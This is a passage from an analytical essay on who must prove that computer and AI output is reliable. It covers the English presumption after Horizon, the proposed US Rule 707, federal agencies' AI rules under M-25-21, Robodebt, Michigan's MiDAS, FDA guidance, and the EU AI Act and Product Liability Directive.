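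Section 69 would probably not have saved the sub-postmasters either. A Fujitsu engineer could have testified that Horizon was working, as the store detective did for the tills, and the court might well have accepted it. Capture, the system before Horizon, provides a partial test of this. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), which reproduces a House of Lords debate, the Labour peer Lord Beamish describes Capture as a faulty accounting program that ran from floppy disks prone to corruption. Some branches used it in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force, and the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters based on its output. The government has agreed to compensate Capture users, but the first appeals were only reaching the Court of Appeal in 2026, and the Post Office chose to contest them. When Beamish first raised the matter, the Post Office had no information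 about the program, and campaigners had to piece together the details.

Both rules depend on whether "the computer" was working, which is an awkward question to ask about a large system. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, points out that electronic evidence often passes through several interdependent layers of software. Horizon could be working at most branches while a fault corrupted the accounts at one. The court needs to know whether a particular figure, for a particular branch and date, is right, and neither rule required anyone to show that.

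### Proposals to replace the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. The foreword described the present rule as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. The ministry wanted any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a program that detects fraud, and not evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and data extracted from phones.

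The last of these examples, the breathalyser, is hard to reconcile with the principle. It calculates its reading, so on the ministry's own distinction it seems to belong with the accounting software. A better reason to exempt it is that police can rely in court only on models that the government has approved. But if that is the reason, the test should be whether someone independent has checked a system, not whether it generates or records.

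In *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), the law reform charity JUSTICE supported an amendment that would have restored admissibility requirements for computer evidence, similar to those in the old section 69.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed a more selective version in March 2026. Parallel Parliament records that her clause would have abolished the presumption and allowed a court to admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This answers most of the objection about cost, because thousands of text messages and speed readings would still be admitted unchallenged. But a defendant could make a reasonable challenge without first producing evidence of a fault, and the prosecution would then have to show that the system was reliable. The clause left a good deal to later rules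 of court, including what makes a challenge reasonable. Those rules would have determined whether a sub-postmaster could challenge a figure by saying only "I didn't take it, so the figure must be wrong."

Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, read out comparisons with other countries' rules, which the justice minister had sent him. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, German courts require that systems pass formal test protocols, and Indian law sets a strict procedure for authentication. Arbuthnot said that criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt. That is a fair answer to the fear that such checks would paralyse the courts, but it doesn't show how much they cost or how many faulty systems they catch.

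The minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases, and through guidance to prosecutors. Chakrabarti accepted this and withdrew her amendment. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, had spoken in February of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. But the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect in October, contained nothing on computer evidence and left the presumption unchanged.

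New procedural rules could still help a great deal. Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how someone who suffers from a software error can make their case without proper access to the system. A rule requiring the proponent to hand over error logs and a list of known faults whenever a defendant raised a plausible challenge would have helped the Horizon defendants more than section 69 would. The rule could also deny the benefit of the presumption to a proponent who refuses, much as courts presume a defect under some product liability laws when a manufacturer withholds evidence. Arbuthnot added that changes to the criminal rules would not help people whom a company sues in the civil courts using evidence from its own software.

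### The gap in the American rules

American federal courts already have a demanding test of reliability, but it was designed for human experts. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show the judge that four things are more likely than not true: the testimony will help the jury or judge who decides the facts, the expert had enough information to work from, the expert's methods are sound, and the expert applied them properly to the case. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have commonly asked whether anyone has tested the method, how often it errs, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it.

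These tests apply when an expert relies on an AI system to reach a conclusion, but they do not clearly apply when the output is offered without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the committee that drafts changes to these rules, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but only "pressed the button" and has no idea how it works. A party can also submit the output with a written certificate and no witness.

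When a party offers a machine's output without an expert, the main hurdle is authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party claims. Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to authenticate the output of a process or system by describing it and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The standard of proof is much lower than for expert testimony under Rule 702. The judge asks only whether there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the process accurate, whereas under Rule 702 the judge must be persuaded that the expert's method is reliable. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a program's method is reliable, but accepts that a reasonable jury could find it accurate. The judge should exclude an expert who relies on the program, but could let the jury see its printout.

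Software that draws conclusions from information should face more scrutiny than software that only copies it. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that software which makes an exact copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert to explain it. If someone then feeds the contents into an AI tool that infers who the owner's associates are, the result is an opinion, and the party offering it should have to show that it is reliable. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under the present rules a judge could admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

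### Rule 707

The committee's remedy was a proposed Rule 707. The original version would have applied Rule 702's four tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a person would have counted as expert testimony. It exempted simple scientific instruments. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report that a patient's lawyers use to argue that a doctor missed a disease.

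The committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment from August until 16 February 2026. The committee's minutes list 59 written comments by the deadline. Only 3 supported the rule outright, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* puts the total at more than 70.

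The sharpest disagreement was over whether AI output should ever reach a jury without an expert to vouch for it. In May 2026 the committee considered three redrafts. One always required an expert to establish reliability before the trial, and another also required an expert at the trial itself, where the other side could cross-examine. The committee preferred a third version, under which the proponent must "ordinarily" provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the court may rely on other proof. The draft's explanatory note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that find a low error rate. (How many successful tests ought to convince anyone is a statistical problem.)

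The note also lists what a judge should usually consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone else can reproduce or audit its output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it
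- whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why it works

The last two items are directly relevant to what went wrong with Horizon. The draft lists them as considerations for the judge, not firm conditions, but a proponent who kept the error records secret would struggle to satisfy them.

If nobody can explain how a system reaches its answers, the judge should usually find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The proponent can overcome this if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and shows, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This compromise seems sensible because nobody can trace every step by which a large neural network reaches an answer, so a strict demand for explanation would exclude most modern AI, however accurate. A measured error rate is also better evidence of reliability than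 a plausible account of how the system works, as long as the tests resemble the case.

The rules assign the work very differently:

| Rule | Who must show what | If nobody shows anything |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69 (England and Wales, until 2000) | Proponent: the computer was working, or any fault made no difference | Court excludes the output |
| Presumption (England and Wales, since 2000) | Opponent: the computer may not have been working. Proponent must then prove that it was | Court admits the output and assumes that the computer worked |
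| Rule 901(b)(9) (US) | Proponent: enough for a reasonable jury to find that the process is accurate | Court excludes the output |
| Redrafted Rule 707 (US, not in force) | Proponent: the output is more likely than not reliable, ordinarily through an expert | Court excludes the output |

Section 69 and Rule 901(b)(9) exclude a machine's output by default, as Rule 707 does, but the party offering the output can satisfy either of the first two with thin evidence. Excluding output by default protects the opposing party only if the standard of proof for admitting it is also strict.

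### Objections and replies

Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice (AAJ), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that judges would apply the stricter tests to routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, had argued that judges would have the good sense to apply the rule only to machines that do something like human thinking. AAJ (2026) was less confident, and noted that the draft's list of simple scientific instruments included a mercury thermometer, which doesn't generate data by machine.

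The redraft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead, drops the exemption for instruments, and excludes facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. Its definition of AI, taken from a 2020 statute, is still broad. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which would include a spam filter. The rule's other condition narrows it to output that would need an expert if a person had given it. The Department of Justice is still unhappy, because much of the technology that prosecutors use combines AI with ordinary software, and somebody would have to decide whether it counts as AI.

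Cost is a more serious problem. An expert who can explain a complex AI system is expensive, and critics quoted in the National Law Review warned of an "uneven playing field" between rich and poor litigants. A tenant who used an AI tool to analyse years of rent records might not be able to afford an expert to defend it. Roth pointed out that the expert might not have to appear in person, since experts already give written evidence at some hearings on reliability. The exception for other proof should also help people who use a well-tested product, if good studies of it are public.

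Without the rule, however, the cost falls on the opponent, who has to pay someone to show that the system is unreliable, usually with less access to it than the proponent has. In criminal cases the proponent is usually the government and the opponent is often a defendant who can't afford a lawyer, so Rule 707 would mostly move the expense to the side that can afford it. As one would expect, the federal defenders favour a rule and the Department of Justice does not.

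The department mainly argued to the committee that the problem had not yet arisen, because parties were not offering AI evidence without experts. It added that judges could already use their general powers over trials to require an expert. Owens replied that federal defenders were seeing such evidence now, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed. A small number of reported disputes would not settle the question, because a defendant who doesn't know that an AI system produced a piece of evidence, or who lacks the means to question it, will not object, and the judge will have nothing to rule on. The early Horizon prosecutions, for example, did not appear to involve a problem with computer evidence.

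One witness at the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) hearing in January objected that Rule 702 is worded for human experts, and asked the committee to write separate standards for machines. The committee answered that experts often present AI output, so with separate standards a judge would have to apply one set of tests to the expert and another to the machine. This answer is reasonable, and the redraft's list of considerations supplies some of the detail the witness wanted.

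### Treating machine output as hearsay

Courts apply even a strict admissibility test before the jury hears the evidence. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, asks whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The draft note to Rule 707 acknowledges this difficulty. The opponent can introduce contrary data or show that the system has given inconsistent answers, and the judge can warn the jury not to assume that output is reliable because a machine produced it, but these measures do not fully replace cross-examination.

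The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed treating machine output as hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, largely because the other side can't cross-examine whoever made the statement. American hearsay rules define a statement as something a person expresses, so they don't cover machine output. Under Bellin's proposal, a lawyer who may not read out an absent expert's letter could not read out a chatbot's answer to the same question either, unless an exception allowed it.

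Treating machine output as hearsay has some advantages over Rule 707. Judges apply the hearsay rule every day, and the party offering the output would have to justify it without anyone first deciding whether it resembled expert testimony. In Britain, Lord Arbuthnot similarly told the House of Lords that evidence derived from a computer is hearsay, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions* (2026).

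The committee doubted that the hearsay rule fits machine output, because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the absent person to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts admit plenty of hearsay without cross-examination when the circumstances make it trustworthy, which weakens the objection. The exceptions to the rule are a harder problem. One of the most widely used covers records that a business keeps in the ordinary course of its work, as Horizon's accounts were, and it requires the opponent to show that such a record is untrustworthy. If this exception applied unchanged to machine output, the output of a company's own software would often get much the same protection that the English presumption gives it, so the proposal would need a narrower exception for machines.

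### Where Rule 707 stands

The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish its redraft yet. It scheduled a symposium for October and planned two panels, one of AI specialists and one of civil and criminal lawyers, to advise on whether the courts need the rule and how to define AI. By early November, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, the effort had stalled over concerns about burdens on litigators, how to define AI, and whether rulemaking was too slow to keep up with the technology. Officials were moving towards shelving it.

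The rulemaking process is slow. Furman told the committee in May that a companion rule on deepfakes could not take effect before December 2028 even if the judiciary published it that summer, and waiting for the symposium meant at least another year's delay. Meanwhile, a federal judge who receives an AI system's conclusion without an expert can admit it under Rule 901(b)(9), on evidence that would not be enough to let a human expert testify to the same opinion.

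## What agencies and product makers must show

Judges rule on an AI system's output only when a dispute reaches them, often years after the system went into use. Administrative and product law can require evidence earlier, and on paper they usually require it from whoever wants to use or sell the system. How much this protects people depends a good deal on who decides whether the requirement applies and what happens when someone doesn't answer an official letter.

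### Before a federal agency uses AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set the main rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued the memorandum, usually called M-25-21. Much of it urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also requires precautions for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's civil rights, safety or access to public services.

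Agencies must presume that 15 listed kinds of use are high-impact. The list includes diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, screening job applicants, detecting fraud against public services and deciding whether someone still qualifies for a benefit. If the fictional benefits agency were federal, its use of the document reader would probably be on the list.

An agency must test a high-impact system before deploying it, and the tests must reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. If the vendor won't share the code or the model, the agency can query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the expected benefit compared with the agency's existing process. The fictional agency could not yet make that comparison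 because nobody has measured its clerks' performance. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, keep suitable human oversight, take feedback, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

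M-25-21 sets no maximum error rate. An official who has seen a system get 12% of test files wrong can still approve it if they judge the risk acceptable. The agency therefore has something like a burden of production. It must have evidence on file, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the agency.

### How an agency overcomes the presumption

An official who thinks that a listed use is not high-impact sends written reasons to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reopen the question at any time. The agency has to publish a summary, and OMB can ask to see the document itself. The agency both argues against the presumption that the use is high-impact and decides whether that argument succeeds, whereas in court a judge would make the decision. The agency also has an interest in the answer, because a use that is not high-impact is exempt from all the required precautions.

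The usual reason is that the output is not "a principal basis" for any decision. In a footnote, Vought accepts that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without its output being a principal basis for the decision. Under the memorandum, a use can also be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a human signature alone is not meant to exempt it. It is hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision or only part of the process. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's version of the rules, discussed this in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Friedler thought it would be much easier to ask whether a system is part of the decision process at all.

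Job screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. In August 2026, however, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, the use remains high-impact if officials approve the output without reading the record behind it.

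This distinction is reasonable in principle, because an official who has read a whole application has their own grounds for the decision. But someone has to check whether officials with 400 applications actually read them, and the testing and monitoring that might reveal this are among the precautions that no longer apply. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions. But Anex-Ries also objected that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them is likely to have a large effect on who gets the job, even if a person makes the final choice.

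### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

An agency can also waive one or more of the precautions for a use it accepts is high-impact. The chief AI officer must first find in writing, after a risk assessment of that particular system, that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify each year that the waiver is still justified.

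Pilots are exempt from the precautions if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has certified them, and people can opt in or out where possible. Even then, the agency must apply the precautions where practicable. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) identifies this exemption as new in M-25-21. The previous memorandum, issued under President Biden, required public notice in plain language, while M-25-21 asks agencies to take feedback from users and the public. A pilot exemption makes sense because an agency often can't learn how a system performs on its own cases without trying it on some of them, but there is a risk that a pilot goes on indefinitely.

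Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the precautions for every high-impact use, and had to "safely discontinue" any that did not comply. They must also have a plan to suspend a high-impact system that is not performing well enough, and must stop using it if they can't adequately reduce the risk. On their face, these rules reverse the usual tendency to keep a system because it is already in use.

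### What the deadline changed

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 AI uses that agencies had listed for 2025. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about precautions. Agencies may have run tests that they didn't report, but outsiders had no way to tell.

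FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes inquiries to 28 agencies. The deadline led the Department of Veterans Affairs to fill in the missing information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdraw four others from deployment. Other agencies complied by reclassifying some systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two general office assistants. The Department of Justice and several others had published no update.

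Relabelling may often be correct, and an office assistant that drafts emails could reasonably be relabelled. Still, the overall pattern suggests that agencies mostly choose the easiest way to get relief from the high-impact rules. They placed 110 uses in the category of presumed high-impact but determined not to be. FedScoop found hardly any waivers, and the one it described, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, was for a tool that the Department of Energy had already classed as not high-impact. An agency that can get the same relief from either a waiver or a determination will naturally choose the determination, which requires a written reason and a published summary, whereas a waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB and a new certificate every year.

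Agencies don't always publish their reasons for reclassifying an AI system. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the DHS border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a justification and deleted its earlier information about precautions. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and also removed its entries about precautions. DHS made one change in the other direction, labelling an airport screening tool high-impact for the first time.

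ICE's failure to test its facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, is harder to excuse. DHS classed the app as high-impact, and agents have used it to identify people they photograph. MeriTalk quotes the department's admission that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind the app. ICE does not own those models, but M-25-21 told agencies in this situation to test the vendor's system from the outside, so lack of ownership is no reason to leave them untested.

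Outside checks on these decisions are weak. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in the spring, and in September its inspector general concluded that it needed better classifications for them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). An inspector general can embarrass an agency but can't reclassify a system. The presumption in M-25-21 has made agencies document more than they otherwise would have, which is somewhat useful to journalists and auditors, but it has done less to make anyone prove that a system works.

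### When an agency acts against a person

The rules are more demanding, at least formally, when an agency wants to take money from someone. The rule that defeated Andrew Ondecko's claim for black lung benefits can work in a recipient's favour at a formal federal hearing. If an agency seeks an order that someone repay a benefit, the agency has the burden of persuasion, so the person should owe nothing if the evidence is evenly balanced.

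A recipient who loses at the hearing will find it harder to win in court. A federal judge normally upholds an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, even if the judge would have decided the other way. The Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) but left deference on facts in place. A mistaken finding about someone's income is therefore much easier to correct at the first hearing than afterwards.

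All of this assumes a hearing, but most people who receive a demand from a government office don't contest it. If the demand becomes a debt unless they object, the agency never has to prove its claim against them, and the design of the letter and the deadline affect the result more than any rule of evidence.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used nothing that most people would now call AI. It compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records had only a total for the year (or for the period of a job), so the program spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

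Suppose someone was out of work for 13 fortnights, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income, then found a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Their income for the year was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the program would count A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight they were on benefits. The method gives the right answer for people with steady incomes, but people who need benefits for part of a year rarely have a steady income.

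The government then asked the recipient to confirm or correct the figures. If the recipient didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were sometimes several years old, officials used the average to calculate a debt. Before Robodebt, staff who noticed a discrepancy would often ask the employer for the missing details. The government still had the legal power to do this, but the new process saved staff the work by leaving it to the recipient.

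In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the Federal Court of Australia, with the government's consent, declared one such demand invalid because the official who made it had no material that could support the conclusion that Deanna Amato owed the money. In burden-of-proof terms, the government had not met even its burden of production.

The scale became clear in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), in which Justice Murphy approved the settlement of a class action. The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from roughly 381,000 of them. It had agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay another A$112 million. After a royal commission uncovered more about what officials had known, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

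These figures count the 433,000 people from whom the government demanded money without adequate evidence. A burden of proof is meant to prevent that mistake. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, and proper records might have shown by how much.

The formal burden did protect people who reached a tribunal. From 2017, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts that rested on averaging alone. The department did not appeal these rulings, though an appeal might have produced a binding precedent, and it kept sending the letters. For more than two years, the tribunal corrected individual debts while the method stayed in use.

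### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let its MiDAS software make fraud findings against claimants automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a Sixth Circuit federal appeal arising from the scheme, describes the software's logic trees, which are fixed sequences of questions and consequences. The software found fraud if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

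When people did not reply, Robodebt let its estimate stand, while MiDAS treated their silence as proof of dishonesty. But people fail to return forms for many innocent reasons, such as having moved house or left the benefit system long before. Many of those who did open the MiDAS notices might not have understood the accusation. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that the notices did not tell claimants clearly enough that the agency was accusing them of fraud, though it did not decide how much this had affected the plaintiffs.

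A state review found that 93% of the automated fraud findings were wrong and that the system had falsely accused at least 20,000 people, Courthouse News reported. The 93% is a share of fraud findings, not of all claims, so it isn't comparable with the benefits agency's 5% limit. But it is the relevant figure for someone accused of fraud.

The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged but staff had some part in. By May 2017 it had finished 14,454 of them and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Making Progress in Reviewing Insurance Fraud Determinations* (2017). At that rate, the 28,000 cases would include about 13,000 wrong accusations, in addition to the 20,000. The University of Michigan (2024) puts the total at about 40,000.

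The 47.5% error rate is the most useful figure for judging the "principal basis" test in M-25-21. Findings that involved staff were wrong much less often, though other differences between the two groups of cases may explain part of the gap. Nearly half of the findings involving staff were still wrong, partly because people and software were applying the same bad method. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged someone's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits, which is essentially the Robodebt error. A clerk who checks only that the software averaged correctly will find nothing wrong. Human review helps only if the reviewer looks at evidence the system did not use or questions how it used the evidence it had.

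Recipients waited more than eight years after the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings for a settlement to receive final approval. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes two Michigan Supreme Court rulings in the case. In 2019 the court allowed the class action but limited it to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, which left out most of the system's first year and a half. In 2022 it held that the plaintiffs could seek money from the state. A judge gave final approval to the $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

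Agencies have a respectable argument for putting some of the work on recipients, because recipients know when they worked and what they earned, and a letter is cheaper than an investigation. An agency that already has fortnightly payslips from an employer can fairly ask the recipient to explain them. But the argument justifies asking for information, not treating its absence as proof. Both governments started from an estimate that could not show a debt by itself, then treated the lack of a reply as the missing evidence.

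### Proof in proportion to risk

Under M-25-21, all the precautions apply if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, and none apply otherwise. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a more graduated rule for drug companies that use AI to produce evidence about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. The proposal is a draft guidance titled *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*.

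The company first states the question it wants to answer and the "context of use", the exact job the model will do in answering it. It then assesses the model's risk from how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence (model influence) and how much harm a wrong answer would do (decision consequence). The company plans tests to suit that risk, ideally discussing the plan with the FDA before running them, and reports the results and any departures from the plan. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

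In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants to use a model to identify low-risk patients who can go home after a dose without being monitored in hospital. The risk is high because the decision would rest on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could also be dangerous, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample of vials before releasing the batch, so the model has less influence and the risk is lower.

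If the tests are not convincing enough, the company can collect more data, add controls, change the model, or reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. The last option is close to what OPM allows when an official independently reviews an applicant's file. Under the FDA's approach, however, a second source of evidence only reduces the proof required for the model, while under OPM's it can remove the requirement.

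The framework is also a practical version of the decision threshold. Decision consequence corresponds roughly to the harm from wrongly trusting the model. But the FDA attaches no percentages to its levels of risk, so a company can't work out in advance how many successful tests it needs. The risk assessment also leaves out the harm from wrongly rejecting a good model, such as the harm to a patient kept in hospital unnecessarily.

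FDA guidance has no legal force, even in final form, and a company may propose another approach. In practice few companies want to depart from the guidance, because the FDA decides whether they can sell a drug. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development, which keep the emphasis on risk and the requirement for a clear context of use.

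### The EU AI Act's presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act puts the burden on the company that sells a "high-risk" system, but also offers a way to lighten it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The company must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which it must declare in the instructions for use.

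"Appropriate" is hard to demonstrate in the abstract. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and the presumption applies once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The EU has regulated toys, lifts and medical devices in much the same way for decades, which saves each manufacturer from having to argue from first principles that its product is safe.

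Like the English presumption about computers, this presumption favours the proponent, but the provider gets it only by doing specified work and keeping records that an inspector can examine. It covers only what the standard covers. If a standard explains how to measure accuracy but not how accurate a benefits system should be, a provider that follows it has shown that it measured accuracy properly, and the customer must still decide whether the system is accurate enough. Authorities can act even against a system that complies with the Act if they find that it presents a risk.

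For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance, with no outside examiner. A provider can also conclude that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but it has to document that assessment before selling the system. Providers have the same incentive as American agencies, but unlike the agencies, they face a national regulator that can inspect the assessment, reclassify the system and fine them if they misclassified it to avoid the rules.

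The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which the Act had set for August 2026. Without standards, a provider can still try to show directly that it complies, but it can't rely on a presumption of compliance.

### When a product causes harm

Another European law, the new Product Liability Directive, changes what an injured person has to prove from 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, people disputed whether software counted as one. As before, the injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

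Proving a defect in an AI system could be extremely difficult for someone who has only the device and a hospital bill. Article 10 therefore requires courts to presume that a product was defective in four situations:

- The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has required it to disclose.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered.
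- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.
- Even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the product was *likely* to be defective.

If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. The fourth situation can apply to causation too, if causation is the part that is too hard to prove.

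The maker can rebut every one of these presumptions. If it is accused of breaching a safety rule, it can show that it complied or that the rule was meant to prevent some other harm. It can answer a claim of obvious malfunction with evidence that the owner had tampered with the device. In the fourth situation, it can dispute that the case is excessively difficult, or that a defect is likely, before the presumption arises. If the presumption does arise, the maker can use test records, logs and expert evidence to show that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

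Breaking one of the AI Act's mandatory safety requirements could trigger the second presumption. A provider that followed the harmonised standards will have much of the evidence it needs for a defence, but it could still be liable, because a product can meet every standard and be defective.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program can use Article 10, but a benefit claimant wrongly told to repay money generally can't. Victims of an AI version of Robodebt would have to rely on administrative law.

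### Whether Article 10 reverses the burden of proof

Manufacturers' associations objected during the negotiations that these presumptions would in effect reverse the burden of proof. They objected most to the fourth. Nearly every AI product is technically complex, so they feared that courts would find excessive difficulty almost automatically, and that the claimant would then have to show only that a defect was likely. A maker that could not explain an accident would have to pay for it, even if its product was sound. The associations added that disclosure would put trade secrets at risk and that companies might keep useful products off the European market, which is the chilling effect that Kaplow describes.

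According to the directive's preamble, the maker knows far more about the product than the injured person does. The maker has the design documents, the training data, the test results and often the logs of the accident. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. In a case about AI, the court can find that a defect is excessively difficult to prove without requiring the claimant to explain how the system works or why that makes the defect hard to prove.

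This reply seems decisive for the first presumption, because a maker can no longer gain by withholding damaging records, as the Post Office did in the Horizon cases. A maker with good records can avoid the presumption by handing them over.

The fourth presumption is harder to defend on the same ground, because it applies when the maker *has* disclosed its evidence and the cause is still unclear. By then the two sides may know almost equally little, and the presumption decides who pays for an accident that nobody can explain. There is a reasonable argument for choosing the maker, which profits from the product, can insure against claims and can spread the cost over all its customers. But that argument is about sharing losses, not access to information, so the associations are right that the presumption does more than make evidence easier to obtain.

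Its effect will depend on how courts interpret "likely", since the directive doesn't define the word and each country has its own standard of proof. If it means more than 50%, claimants would gain very little in Ireland, where that is already the civil standard. In Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be personally convinced that a fact is true, it would lower the standard of proof a great deal.

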